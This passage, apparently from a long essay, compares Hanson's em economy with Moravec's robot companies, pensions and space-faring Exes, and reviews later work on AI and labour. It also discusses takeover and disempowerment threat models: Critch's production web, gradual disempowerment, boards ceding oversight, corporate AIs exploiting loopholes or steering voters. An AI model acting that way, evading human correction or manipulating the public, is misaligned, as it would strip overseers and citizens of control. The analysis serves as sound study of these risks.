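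In a 2026 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones models how much bottlenecks could slow growth. The tasks in his model economy depend on one another like the links of a chain, so the slow tasks that only people can do hold back the fast ones. Jones thinks growth might exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually removed nearly all of these weak links. He does not model ems, but at 5 per cent, income would double every fourteen years, which is more than a hundred times as long as the doubling time in Hanson's scenario.

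The prediction about wages does not depend on such rapid growth. If copying is cheap and enough uploads are willing to be copied, the number of workers can grow faster than demand for them in an economy that doubles every ten years as easily as in one that doubles every month. Slower growth would mainly reduce the returns human investors could expect.

Caplan also asks why employers would not motivate ems with pain. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain now, which suggests that it does not work well, and that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. Caplan replies that employers avoid pain because free workers would quit, and that Stalin got a bomb from nuclear scientists who feared execution. Caplan's argument is stronger. When wages are low, an owner saves little by not paying an em but might still profit by making it work harder. The outcome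 depends on whether ems have a legal right to leave.

Caplan also objects that employers would choose to copy humble workaholics who never complain, whereas Hanson predicts the ems' habits largely by analogy with ordinary people. Hanson's own account of selection supports Caplan's point. This makes Hanson's chapters on romance, religion and politics less reliable, but it strengthens the prediction of low wages, since such workers would accept lower pay.

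Caplan's last economic argument is that ems might seize the property of human investors. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, he calculates, the chance would be about 40 per cent in every human year. This assumes about a hundred generations of ems a year, each with an independent chance of seizing the property. Hanson hopes that ems will respect human property because their own savings depend on the same laws and banks. If that is right, the risk would be lower in each generation but would still accumulate quickly.

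In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson and Hughes (2007) disputed whether governments could keep wages up. James Hughes, a bioethicist, complained that Hanson had ignored minimum wages, limits on working hours and other ordinary labour laws. He suggested requiring every upload to spend at least 30 per cent of its computing time on itself. Hanson replied that economists usually start with a low-regulation model and that he was not recommending one. He then gave an example of the difficulties regulators would face.

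In the example, an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. John Smith, an upload, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. Secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies would not report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer in the world that could run uploads efficiently. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, but he expected surveillance to become cheaper too. Hanson doubted that regulators could raise upload wages more than about tenfold.

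Hanson also pointed out that a high minimum wage would prevent most uploads from existing. If the number of uploads employers hired varied with the wage to the power of −2, a wage a hundred times higher would leave work for only one upload in ten thousand. Hughes saw no injustice in this, because people who never exist have no rights. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living was a good deed, so preventing vast numbers of such lives was a loss to weigh against higher pay. The fall in wages depends on a multipolar world, because a singleton that controlled all the computers could set the number of copies, and with it the wage.

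### What Hanson left out

Hanson kept speed, copying, backups and travel by signal, but he dropped merging and most self-editing. In 1994 he wrote that once people could merge distinct copies or split off parts of minds, the upload era would be over and many of his conclusions might no longer apply. *The Age of Em* mentions merging only briefly, among possible variations on its main scenario. Ems can read the surface of each other's thoughts by putting matching parts of their brains into the same state, but they remain separate people.

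One reason for this is that Hanson assumes ems will arrive before anyone knows how a whole brain stores memories. Copying a scanned brain requires only a good model of its cells, but combining two people's memories would require that further knowledge, so he allows only a limited set of tweaks. In Moravec's forecast, machines cleverer than people already existed and could work out how to do the redesign.

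The other reason is that standard economic theory deals with individuals who have fairly stable wants, which Moravec's merged minds would not have. The contract lawyer has to judge whether a copy's life would be worth living, and the copy has to repay its loan. If the copy merged with two other people, it would be unclear who owed the money or whose standard of living counted.

Alexander doubts that tweaks would stay small. He points out on Slate Star Codex that researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of one mind, change one region without affecting a body, and reload anyone they harmed. Brain science would then advance much faster than it does today. If he is right, the period in which minds can be copied but not redesigned could be short even as the ems experience time, and the detailed predictions would hold for only part of the era Hanson describes.

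### Which comes first

All of this depends on human minds still being worth hiring when ems arrive. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected ems within roughly a century and thought AI that does not copy brains would be less than halfway to human ability by then. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) called slow progress in such AI one of the book's most important assumptions.

Hanson based his estimate on informal conversations in which he asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander objected that AI researchers in formal surveys gave dates less than fifty years away, and that Hanson had not put his question to any neuroscientists before deciding that ems would take about a century. He added that engineers usually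 build a machine before they understand the living thing that does the same job, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that did not flap its wings.

By his own account, Hanson gave the book's analysis at least a 5 per cent chance of proving useful, without assuming that ems come first. In a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he raised this to 80 per cent. He argued that old technologies often survive beside new ones when the jobs are varied enough, as walking has survived the car. In his view, mental work is extremely varied and ems would have the same fast hardware as other software, so they could win back jobs that people had lost to computers. He thought the book would still be a useful guide even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income. His argument assumes that no single team will suddenly invent a machine that can do nearly everything. He called the idea of such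 an invention "pretty crazy".

By late 2026 the assumption that AI would advance slowly looks wrong. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of 35 when he ran it. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Developers built these systems without scanning a brain, and nobody can yet fully emulate even a worm.

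Hanson was partly right about how AI would develop. No single team has taken over the world's mental work, and employers still need people. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, argues that AI has not yet displaced human labour, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking the jobs. But Hanson expected capable software to accumulate slowly from many specialized tools, and thought matching brains at what they do best would require unrealistic investments for a long time. Instead, a few companies spent enormous sums training general-purpose models that handle law, mathematics and programming.

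Ems could still matter if progress in AI stalled before it could replace people, and brain scanning caught up over the following decades. This is possible, but it requires much more specific conditions than the scenario Hanson described. Moravec's forecast of whether AI or ems would come first has done better so far.

The economics of copying also applies to AI models, which require no brain scans. A company can train a model once and run any number of copies, each ready to work immediately, and faster chips speed up every copy. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that the economist Anton Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, has warned that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion in growth within three years. This resembles the growth argument in *The Age of Em*, with trained models in place of ems.

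The middle of the contract-lawyer argument does not apply to AI models, which do not take out loans or decide whether a copy's life would be worth living on the wage. A model's owner decides how many copies to run, so competition pushes the price of the work towards the cost of computing without anyone first having to find someone like Beth. The model's owner and its hardware suppliers receive what would have been a worker's wage. Ann and Beth might still lose their jobs, without having any copies of themselves at work.

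### How much Hanson took from Moravec

In his closing remarks to Hanson and Hughes, Hanson recalled writing his 1994 article over the Christmas holiday of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate study in economics. He had followed speculation about the future for years and thought that the people who wrote it knew physics, biology and psychology but little social science. He wanted to apply simple economic theory to an already familiar scenario.

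The acknowledgements support this account. Hanson thanks ten people for earlier discussions, many of them on a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, and twelve others, including Moravec and Vinge, for comments on drafts. His reference list omits *Mind Children*, which had described copying, backups and faster thought six years earlier. The seven works it does list include Merkle's report on mapping brains, an economics paper on how selection shapes preferences, and *The Silicon Man*, a novel Hanson cites for its fictional account of uploading.

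Hanson may still have read the book, since people often don't cite sources that everyone around them knows. He could have found those abilities in novels, on the mailing list or in Moravec's book, and very likely found them in more than one. The loan, the minimum acceptable wage and the selection of willing workers are standard economics, and *After Life* contains nothing like them.

Hanson has since credited the idea of ems to no one in particular, telling MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that science fiction and futurism had long discussed them. His published chapter summaries of *The Age of Em* do not name Moravec either, though summaries rarely name anyone. When Hughes, in his debate with Hanson, praised Moravec for proposing a universal pension, Hanson quoted the remark but replied only that taking no position on such a policy did not mean he opposed it.

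## Robot companies that support a retired humanity

*The Age of Robots* (1993) centres on the universal pension that Hughes admired. Moravec (1991) had described only part of this idea in *The Universal Robot*. He wrote that machines would run the companies and do the research, and that production could move into space and leave Earth as "a nature preserve subsidized from space". He did not explain who would collect the subsidy or why the machines would pay it, but the 1993 essay addresses both questions.

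### Why wages would stop returning to customers

In the essay, Moravec starts with the industrial revolution. Factories ruined people who worked at home, and millions of them competed for a few jobs tending the machines. Over time, political reform halved working hours, which created more jobs and pushed pay up. Moravec thought shorter hours would eventually stop being a remedy. If robots could do almost everything, the working day would have to shrink to practically nothing for everyone to have a job.

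Displaced workers would move into services, until almost everybody earned a living by amusing somebody else. Moravec worried about where the customers would get their money. A singer can live by singing because farmers and factory workers buy tickets, and the singer then spends the money on food and clothes. Robots don't buy tickets, so as they replace the farmers and factory workers, money piles up in the companies that make essential goods, and "the return channel chokes off". In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

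Shareholders were an exception, he noted, because they would keep their income when machines replaced workers and would still spend their dividends on services. Moravec compared this with feudal society, in which serfs did the work of robots and land took the place of capital. The luckiest commoners sold fine goods to the gentry, and the rest scraped by on trade with one another. He doubted that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would tolerate such an arrangement for long.

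### Following 100 units of sales

To see what a tax would change, suppose companies sell goods worth 100 units a year to the public, and a small group owns all the shares. The owners spend 40 per cent of their income on goods and 20 per cent on other people's services, and save the remaining 40 per cent. Everyone else spends their whole income on goods.

| | Human workers | Robots, no tax | Robots, 50% tax |
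|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Pensions | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Dividends | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Owners' spending on goods | 16 | 40 | 20 |
| Owners' spending on services | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Money the owners keep | 16 | 40 | 20 |
| Income of everyone else | 68 | 20 | 60 |
| Next year's sales if the owners hoard | 84 | 60 | 80 |

If the owners hoard what they keep, untaxed robot companies sell 60 units in the second year, 36 in the third and about 22 in the fourth. The tax slows this decline but does not stop it.

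Owners usually invest their money rather than hoard it, though, so it buys machines and buildings from other companies, and total sales stay at 100 in all three cases. Moravec's overflowing warehouses are therefore unlikely. The greater danger is that companies stop producing for the public and supply the owners and one another instead, while everyone else's income falls from 68 to 20. A tax matters mainly because it determines who gets the goods.

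With sales of 100, bringing everyone else back to 68 would take a 60 per cent tax. If robots doubled output at the same prices, a 17.5 per cent tax would be enough. This helps explain Moravec's confidence that a democracy could afford a very high minimum income, since a modest tax can support people who earn nothing as output grows.

Some signs suggest that wages are becoming less important, but they are hard to interpret. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a modern version of the choked channel, in which AI replaces wages and spending then falls. It reports that labour's share of American income has dropped about 19 per cent from its 1960 peak, and that each dollar changed hands 2.19 times a year in 1997 and 1.41 times in 2025. It links this slowdown to a shift of income from workers, who spend most of their income, to owners, who save more. But years of low interest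 rates and money creation by the central bank could also have slowed spending.

Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that wages in all twelve industrialized economies it studies would rise if new technology reduced labour's share, because each worker would have more productive equipment. The result assumes competitive markets. If labour's share falls because a few firms have gained the power to overcharge, wages fall too. Most people still live on wages, and the long decline in labour's share began well before modern AI, so Moravec's first stage has at most started.

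### Shares for everyone, or a pension from birth

Moravec took his first remedy from James Albus, who ran the automation division of the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory. In the early 1980s, Albus proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Most people would live on the dividends. Some would sell or waste their shares, but they could work for others. Moravec thought this less radical than it sounded, because Americans already owned most of the country's capital through their pension funds.

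Moravec's own proposal used Social Security, the American public pension, which mostly transfers money from today's workers to today's pensioners. He expected that there would soon be too few workers to support the large generation born after the Second World War, and that the government would top up the fund from general taxes. Taxes on companies could then pay for pensions. He told Blair that the scheme could go on to retire workers displaced by automation in "progressively descending age brackets". People in their early sixties might qualify first, then those in their fifties, and so on down to newborn babies. In 1995 he summarized the idea to *Wired* as taxing the corporations and paying everyone "lifetime social-security payments", according to Elon University's archive of predictions.

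The pension plan's advantage is that each step looks like a small change to a familiar programme. Nobody has to seize a company or decide in advance how far automation will go. So far, however, pension ages have risen instead of falling. The United States is raising the age for a full pension from 65 to 67 because its pension system still depends on workers.

Shares give their owners a legal claim on the companies that does not depend on elections, but an owner who sells at the wrong time can lose everything. Moravec preferred a pension, which people cannot sell but the next parliament can cut, so his plan depended on voters staying in charge permanently.

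Moravec concluded that human beings are well suited to being idle rich. He pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil pays for foreign workers who do much of what robots would do. Within a generation, the rulers had spread the wealth widely through free schooling, health care and undemanding government jobs, and most citizens seemed content. He also cited Switzerland, where prosperity helped people with different languages and religions live together peacefully, and hunter-gatherers, who in a good climate could find several days' food in an afternoon.

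*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI companies on the tokens (small pieces of text) their models process, draws the opposite lesson from oil states. It argues that a government funded by oil has less reason to look after its citizens because it does not need them to be productive, and that the same would be true of a government funded by AI taxes. The paper exaggerates when it says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, though the description fits Venezuela much better. Together, the examples suggest that a state with this kind of income can support its people generously or neglect them. In the Gulf monarchies Moravec admired, rulers chose to share the money, so those countries are poor evidence that voters could make rulers share it.

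### How people would stay in charge

Robot companies would start with the legal status that corporations have now. A corporation can own property and make contracts, but it has no right to life, and a court can fine, restrict or dissolve it even if it employs nobody. A robot company's largest expense would be tax, and most of its income would come from human customers.

Moravec expected that only humans would vote, and that they would use their power mainly to protect their pensions. He saw no reason to extend the vote to robots, however intelligent, and had few qualms about keeping them in what he called "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving people takes force and constant vigilance because people inherit needs of their own, but an engineer can build a robot that enjoys serving. He compared such robots with worker ants and self-sacrificing mothers.

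A company much cleverer than its judges might be difficult to punish after it had broken the law, so Moravec wanted to control its motives in advance. He expected a company's mind to have powerful modules for reasoning and simulation, which would work out plans, and much simpler modules that would score the results as good or bad. Lawmakers would dictate the scoring. They might include the whole of corporate law, with human rights and competition rules, and give each rule a weight to settle conflicts.

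For example, a company might work out that a secret deal with a rival would double its profits. Its competition rule would give the deal such a low score that the company would not want it. Moravec thought companies built this way would have no desire to cheat and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

Moravec also planned for the possibility that accident or human malice might produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence. "Police" clauses in the core law would require law-abiding companies to act together against it, by refusing to trade with it or by using force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make an overgrown company split into competitors, so that no rogue could be too strong for the rest. A third set of clauses would restrict what companies could sell to people, since a person with a grudge and the right machines could do great harm.

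The police clauses require companies to cooperate closely, but the antitrust clauses require them to stay separate, so somebody would have to decide in advance which rule takes precedence in a crisis. Splitting up large companies also does little to protect against a flaw in the core law, because every company would carry the same text. If one company were tempted to exploit a loophole, all of them might be, including those doing the policing.

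### The weak points Moravec saw

Moravec knew that clever companies might find "creative interpretations" of their built-in laws. He expected a period of tuning, in which people would watch the companies and adjust the laws until the companies behaved as intended. This works if people can recognize a bad interpretation and still have the power to correct it, but a company that is good at finding loopholes may also be able to make its conduct look harmless.

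Taxes were another weakness. Moravec expected cities and large countries to lose importance as people scattered into small communities, which he called tribes. The tribes would collect most of the tax. Companies would operate worldwide and need no trained workforce, so a poor country could attract them by taxing them less. Tribes that taxed too heavily would lose their revenue, and he thought they would learn moderation, as earlier tribes had after overusing their land.

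The comparison with overused land is too reassuring, because a tribe that overgrazes its pasture harms itself, while a tribe that undercuts its neighbours' taxes gains at their expense. Competition could push tax revenue below what people need to live on, even though the companies could easily afford more. Tribes could avoid some of this by taxing sales to their own residents, which companies could not escape by relocating, but this works only while companies need human customers.

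The third weakness is the most serious. Common goods would be too cheap to earn much profit, so companies would have to keep inventing new products for increasingly jaded customers. This would require ever more accurate models of human psychology, which Moravec thought the companies would also use to steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". The companies would not need a hostile motive, because their work would already involve understanding customers.

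Those customers are also the voters, and every other safeguard depends on their votes. A company that can persuade people to want a product can probably persuade them to want lower company taxes or a looser reading of the law. Moravec proposed no clause against manipulation. He may have minded this less than most readers would, because he never expected the arrangement to last. In the synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that "tame" superintelligences could support people "for a while", given advance planning and "diligent maintenance". The Futurist (1999) forecast a long, idyllic retirement from about 2050, but added that robots might surpass people so far that people would be left with the status of pets.

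### Living on capital in Hanson's economy

Hanson expected people who had lost their wages to uploads to live on what they owned rather than on a pension. If they diversified their investments enough, they could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". He thought this advice applied equally if AI arrived before uploads.

This resembles Albus's plan without the free shares, so it leaves out people who own little when wages fall. Hanson's fallback, a tax on uploads, was only second-best. It would slow the growth of wealth, and governments would still have to work out who had lost and how much. He noted that political systems had often failed to find such deals.

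Hanson and Moravec disagreed more sharply about security. Moravec relied on built-in obedience and denied robots the vote. An upload has the motives of the person it came from, so nobody can design it to enjoy servitude. Hanson thought it especially unwise to treat uploads as property or tax them heavily. He argued that short people could rise up one night and kill the tall, but don't because they have tall friends and know that another group might be next. Rebellions are more common when a group lives apart, so he wanted uploads to live among people and use the same banks and markets.

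Hanson also could not easily limit the vote to humans if uploads were to belong fully to society. He noted that copying would make "one man, one vote" hard to apply, since someone could create a million voters. His human investors therefore depend on uploads continuing to respect property, whereas Moravec's pensioners depend on engineers getting the built-in laws right.

Moravec and Hanson were thinking about these problems in the same circle. Moravec's essay appeared in the proceedings of the first Extropy Institute conference in April 1994, and Hanson's article is dated a month earlier. Neither text discusses the other's plan for supporting people.

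### An economy that no longer needs customers

Moravec assumed that robot companies would keep needing human customers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Critch (2021) describes what might happen if they did not. In his main story, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and the software soon does most of the managing. Firms that refuse it fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another in materials, construction, power and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that can run without any outside company.

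The human staff leave with very generous retirement packages, and the public enjoys plentiful cheap goods. Governments lose track of the companies, which have stopped using ordinary money. Courts cannot easily find fault with them, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who seem to be doing well. By the time people realize that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend too heavily on the companies to stop them. The machines gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

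Critch tells several versions of the story to show that the details hardly affect the outcome. Engineers may lose their jobs before managers, or banks may automate instead of being bypassed. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones have to follow or fall behind. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking, and that person usually catches up.

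Moravec had described similar companies, which also give displaced workers a comfortable retirement, move to places with lower taxes and learn to keep the public happy. In a faster version of Critch's story, automated organizations build 100,000 free houses a day and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Moravec's companies might do the same if it were cheaper than paying tax.

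The forecasts differ on what the companies value and who buys from them. Moravec expected motives to sit in a simple module that lawmakers could write. Critch's companies have their motives in large, opaque networks that developers have trained to do business well, so nobody can simply insert a law. Moravec's companies also go bankrupt unless they please people. In the example above, untaxed owners had 40 units to invest after buying all the goods and services they wanted. If companies controlled that money and kept reinvesting it in one another, sales to people would make up a shrinking share of their business, and customers would lose influence over them.

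Competition therefore has opposite effects in the two accounts. Moravec wanted antitrust law to keep companies numerous and weak enough to control. In a later exchange about the post, Critch cited antitrust law as one reason boards might fail to agree to slow down. If each company must keep up with its rivals, breaking companies up could make the problem worse. But a breakup would also make it harder for one company to seize control, so policymakers would have to decide which danger was greater.

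Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, who research AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its owner wants), thought Critch had described an ordinary alignment failure. Christiano asked how the aim of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine in the company had that aim. Such a company could automate, trade and invest as efficiently as any other and still give the proceeds to its owners. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as to secure electricity.

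Critch answered that loyalty comes in degrees. An automated chief executive might at first meet the board regularly to check its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but none dares to be the only one that does. Small departures compound, so a system that keeps 99.99 per cent of what matters at each step has practically nothing left after a million steps.

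This account of how boards could lose control is plausible, but Christiano's point still limits it. A board that notices the company drifting has a strong reason to intervene, and Critch has to explain why none does so in time. A reviewer of the post also objected that it assumes markets always adopt the most efficient method, although large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. Critch's argument is stronger when applied to Moravec's plan, because the people with the most to lose there are pensioners, who sit on no boards and see only the finished goods.

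### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued more broadly that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI becomes a better substitute for people in nearly every role, that need disappears, and people could lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power. Losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in the others. For example, a public without wages has less money to influence politics, and a government that no longer depends on its workers has less reason to protect their incomes.

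On this view, Moravec's pension becomes unreliable just when everyone needs it, because the public can tax the companies only while the government still answers to voters. *Position* concludes that countries should pass AI taxes early, before their governments lose the incentive to do so. Moravec's plan to extend an existing pension one age group at a time could fit this advice if the first steps came before mass unemployment.

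Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that people would still own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than half. He agreed that most people might lose power, but expected it to pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. He could not see why a few dozen people with truthful AI advisers would compete until they too lost control. He roughly guessed that everyone losing power after the alignment problem has been solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

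The outcome Davidson considers more likely is close to the feudal society Moravec described, except that the commoners' votes no longer help them. Moravec thought democracy would prevent such a society, but he was relying on governments that still needed their citizens.

Kulveit answered that people can keep ownership on paper after they have lost control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the king, as its predecessors have since about the thirteenth century, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another commentator objected that British kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered his fate. The example shows that a legal title can outlast authority, but it is weaker evidence that authority can be lost unnoticed.

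Neither man mentions Moravec in this exchange, even though Critch names his post's forerunners, including the "ascended economy", Scott Alexander's term for a network of companies that runs without people. There is no evidence here that Moravec's robot companies influenced these later accounts, though they are similar. Writers who start from automated firms and tax competition could easily arrive at the same problems without reading him.

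*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes the newer scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Moravec assumed this too. His robots improve on schedule while most people lose their jobs, although he wrote that the industrial revolution needed difficult political changes before ordinary people benefited. A similar upheaval could delay the robots or produce a government with very different plans for the robot companies.

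Davidson proposed a safeguard much like Albus's trusts. The state would tax AI once to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. Nobody could sell their birthright, and people would not depend on a new vote each year. The state would still have to enforce everyone's claim, but Davidson pointed out that property already depends on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf replied that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Moravec's retired humanity would be in the pensioner's position, because the companies would not need its work and it could not replace what it had lost.

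## Ex-humans and ex-companies competing in space

People living on a robot-funded pension could choose to leave Earth. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec lets everyone improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan, but only "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wants more has to move to space and stop being legally human.

### The exile bargain

Moravec proposed exile because he expected trouble whether governments banned people from turning themselves into robots or allowed it. Under a ban, some would do it secretly, and he foresaw "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. Without a ban, transformed people could damage the planet on purpose or by accident, because the laws built into robot companies would not bind them.

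Emigrants lose the pension, the vote, the right to live on Earth and the protection of the corporate police. Their severance payment should be enough for a comfortable homestead in space, and after that Earth will neither help them nor interfere with them.

Moravec thought voters might also allow "a small hedging of bets", in which one copy of a person stayed on Earth, psychologically modified to prefer staying, while the public helped pay for a bolder copy to emigrate. The limit of one copy on Earth matters because someone who left ten behind might claim ten pensions and ten votes.

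The clause makes the bargain kinder but a weaker deterrent to emigration. Emigrants would otherwise lose everything they have on Earth, but the clause lets one copy keep the pension and the vote, so every pensioner has a reason to send a second self into space at public expense. Voters could end up paying for a large population of powerful beings whom they had promised never to control. The clause also requires someone to consent to a change in the mind of the copy who stays. On Moravec's view of identity, this is the person's own choice, because both copies are that person at the moment of copying. Someone who rejects that view might object that one person had agreed to alter another.

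### How a company becomes an Ex

In Moravec's forecast, companies have different reasons to leave Earth. Large, dangerous facilities on Earth attract high taxes, but companies need enormous research projects to compete for customers. Machines do well in the sunlit vacuum of space, where a company can also isolate dangerous organisms. Moravec expected companies to send small "seed" colonies to asteroids, where robots would use local material and energy to build facilities of almost any size. A finished research division would send new designs home and receive news about what customers wanted.

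If the parent firm fails, the division has no customers, taxes or supervisor. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

The orphaned division still has its built-in laws, but Moravec gives two reasons they would matter less. They mostly concern dealings with people and tax collectors, who are rare in the asteroid belt. The division also keeps redesigning itself, with no human voters to decide what each new design must include. A rule against selling weapons to people might go unused for decades before a redesign dropped it. Lawmakers could require each division to shut down when its parent company failed, but this would work only if the division had not already removed that rule.

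Ex-humans have no built-in laws to lose. As they and the ex-companies swap design tips, it becomes hard to tell which began as people.

### An ecology of Exes

Moravec expected the Exes to specialize much as living things do. Some would defend territory near a planet, close to the sun or out among the comets, and others would leave for nearby stars. They would trade inventions, skills and whole personalities over a communication network. Small Exes would merge into larger ones, and large ones would divide or found colonies. Hardware and software parasites would also evolve, many from parts of larger beings that had begun to act in their own interest. He compared the scene to pond water under a microscope, except that some of the creatures might be the size of planets.

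Moravec thought intelligent beings would settle most conflicts by surrender, compromise, joint venture or merger. But an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten" by a rival, which would take its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts and reorganize them for its own purposes. He thought this might be the usual fate of people who stayed on Earth too long before leaving.

Readers disagreed about how sinister this was. Samantha Atkins doubted on a mailing list that Exes would lie in wait for newcomers, and then, in January 2001, Jim Fehlinger posted the relevant passages from *Robot*. They repeat the forecast that slow newcomers may routinely be eaten, but they don't describe an ambush. In the book, some ex-humans spend their severance pay on fast starships and escape because they are "morsels too tiny to be worth pursuit". Others agree in advance on terms for their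 absorption, which Moravec compares to students meeting recruiters and to Faust selling his soul.

The comfortable homestead that Earth pays for may therefore be a poor investment. A settler who stays there and grows slowly is easy prey, and the danger increases as established Exes grow. Voters could offer more money, but they would then be equipping a stronger rival to Earth.

### Reputation and constitutions

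Moravec expected reputation to restrain violence. A human can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, he wrote, but an Ex could remember billions, as a credit bureau does. Since Exes might live indefinitely, a cheat would keep losing partners for a very long time. He also doubted that ex-humans would give up ordinary decency, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?"

An invented example shows when this works. A large Ex earns 1 unit a year by trading with a small neighbour and could gain 50 units at once by eating it. If the Ex can earn 1 per cent a year on its investments, the future trade is worth 100 units today, so it does better to keep trading. If it can earn 10 per cent, the trade is worth only 10 units, so it does better to eat the neighbour. But if it has twenty such partners, and eating one would make the rest refuse to trade with it, then even at 10 per cent it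 would lose trade worth 200 units to gain 50.

Reputation can therefore deter attacks even in a fast-growing economy, but only if others learn of an attack, recognize the attacker after it has redesigned itself, and are willing to lose business by shunning it. Newcomers from Earth get the least protection because they have little to sell, and established Exes may not feel threatened by a partner that consumes only slow settlers.

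Moravec also expected each Ex to divide its mind into a detailed design, which it would change often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which it would seldom change and would deliberately not question. He compared the two parts to a nation's laws and constitution, or to a person's knowledge and fundamental beliefs. An Ex would keep the principles that had worked so far because even a superintelligence cannot foresee all the results of a trait such as generosity or aggression.

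A stable constitution could help other Exes trust a partner whose body and abilities had changed completely. It could still be aggressive, because aggressive rules can last as long as generous ones. Moravec expected ex-companies to keep much of corporate law, even though he had just argued that their laws would lose importance. Both could be partly true, since rules about honest dealing might survive because they attract partners, while rules that protect distant humans would bring an Ex no such benefit.

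An Ex might occasionally alter its constitution or adopt part of another's, and versions that worked well would slowly spread. Moravec called these constitutions both the DNA and the moral code of the world after biology.

### What the selection argument needs

Small differences in growth become large if they last. Suppose that two lineages of Exes each start with one tonne of machinery, and that one grows by 10 per cent a period and the other by 9 per cent. After 100 periods the faster lineage is two and a half times as large as the slower one. After 500 periods it is about 96 times as large:

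(1.10 ÷ 1.09)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 96

The faster lineage now has 99 per cent of the machinery without having attacked anyone. But this result depends on faithful inheritance. If 1 per cent of the faster lineage adopted slower habits each period, its fast-growing members would increase by only 8.9 per cent per period and would never take over. Constitutions that rarely change make Exes predictable. They would also help to prevent such lapses, which strengthens selection among Exes.

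The lineages also need unclaimed resources. By period 500 the slower one would have about 5 × 10¹⁸ tonnes of machinery, twice the mass of the asteroid belt, and the faster one would have most of the mass of Mars. If they had only the asteroids to use, they would run out of material before period 450. After that, a lineage could grow only by taking matter from others or, as Moravec argued in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, by using its own matter more efficiently.

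If the slower lineage can defend its territory, it stays rich and only its share of the total shrinks. Otherwise, the faster lineage can consume it. Moravec's forecast assumes that attacks often succeed, at least against an opponent that has fallen far behind.

### How long Earth would be safe

Moravec expected the frontier to develop faster than Earth's deliberately slow "tame economy" because it would have more competition and fewer rules. He suggested extending the companies' police clauses into a planetary defence. But if Earth's defenders began with a thousand times the resources of the Exes and grew by 2 per cent a period while the Exes grew by 10 per cent, the Exes would catch up after about 92 periods.

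In a passage of *Robot* that Fehlinger quotes, Moravec himself warns that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever" and that something from space will eventually "come back to bite". Hal Finney, a programmer on a futurists' mailing list, also described Moravec's plan to exile the machines as one that would bring only temporary stability, in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997).

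According to the *Wired* article archived by Elon University, the machines should find human activity historically interesting and remember people as their ancestors. That would give them a reason to keep records of humanity, but not necessarily to leave Earth alone.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Five years after Moravec's essay, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) presented a mathematical model of competition at a frontier. Hanson credits the idea to a comment by Carl Feynman that selection might determine how colonists behave there. He does not cite Moravec or thank him in the acknowledgements.

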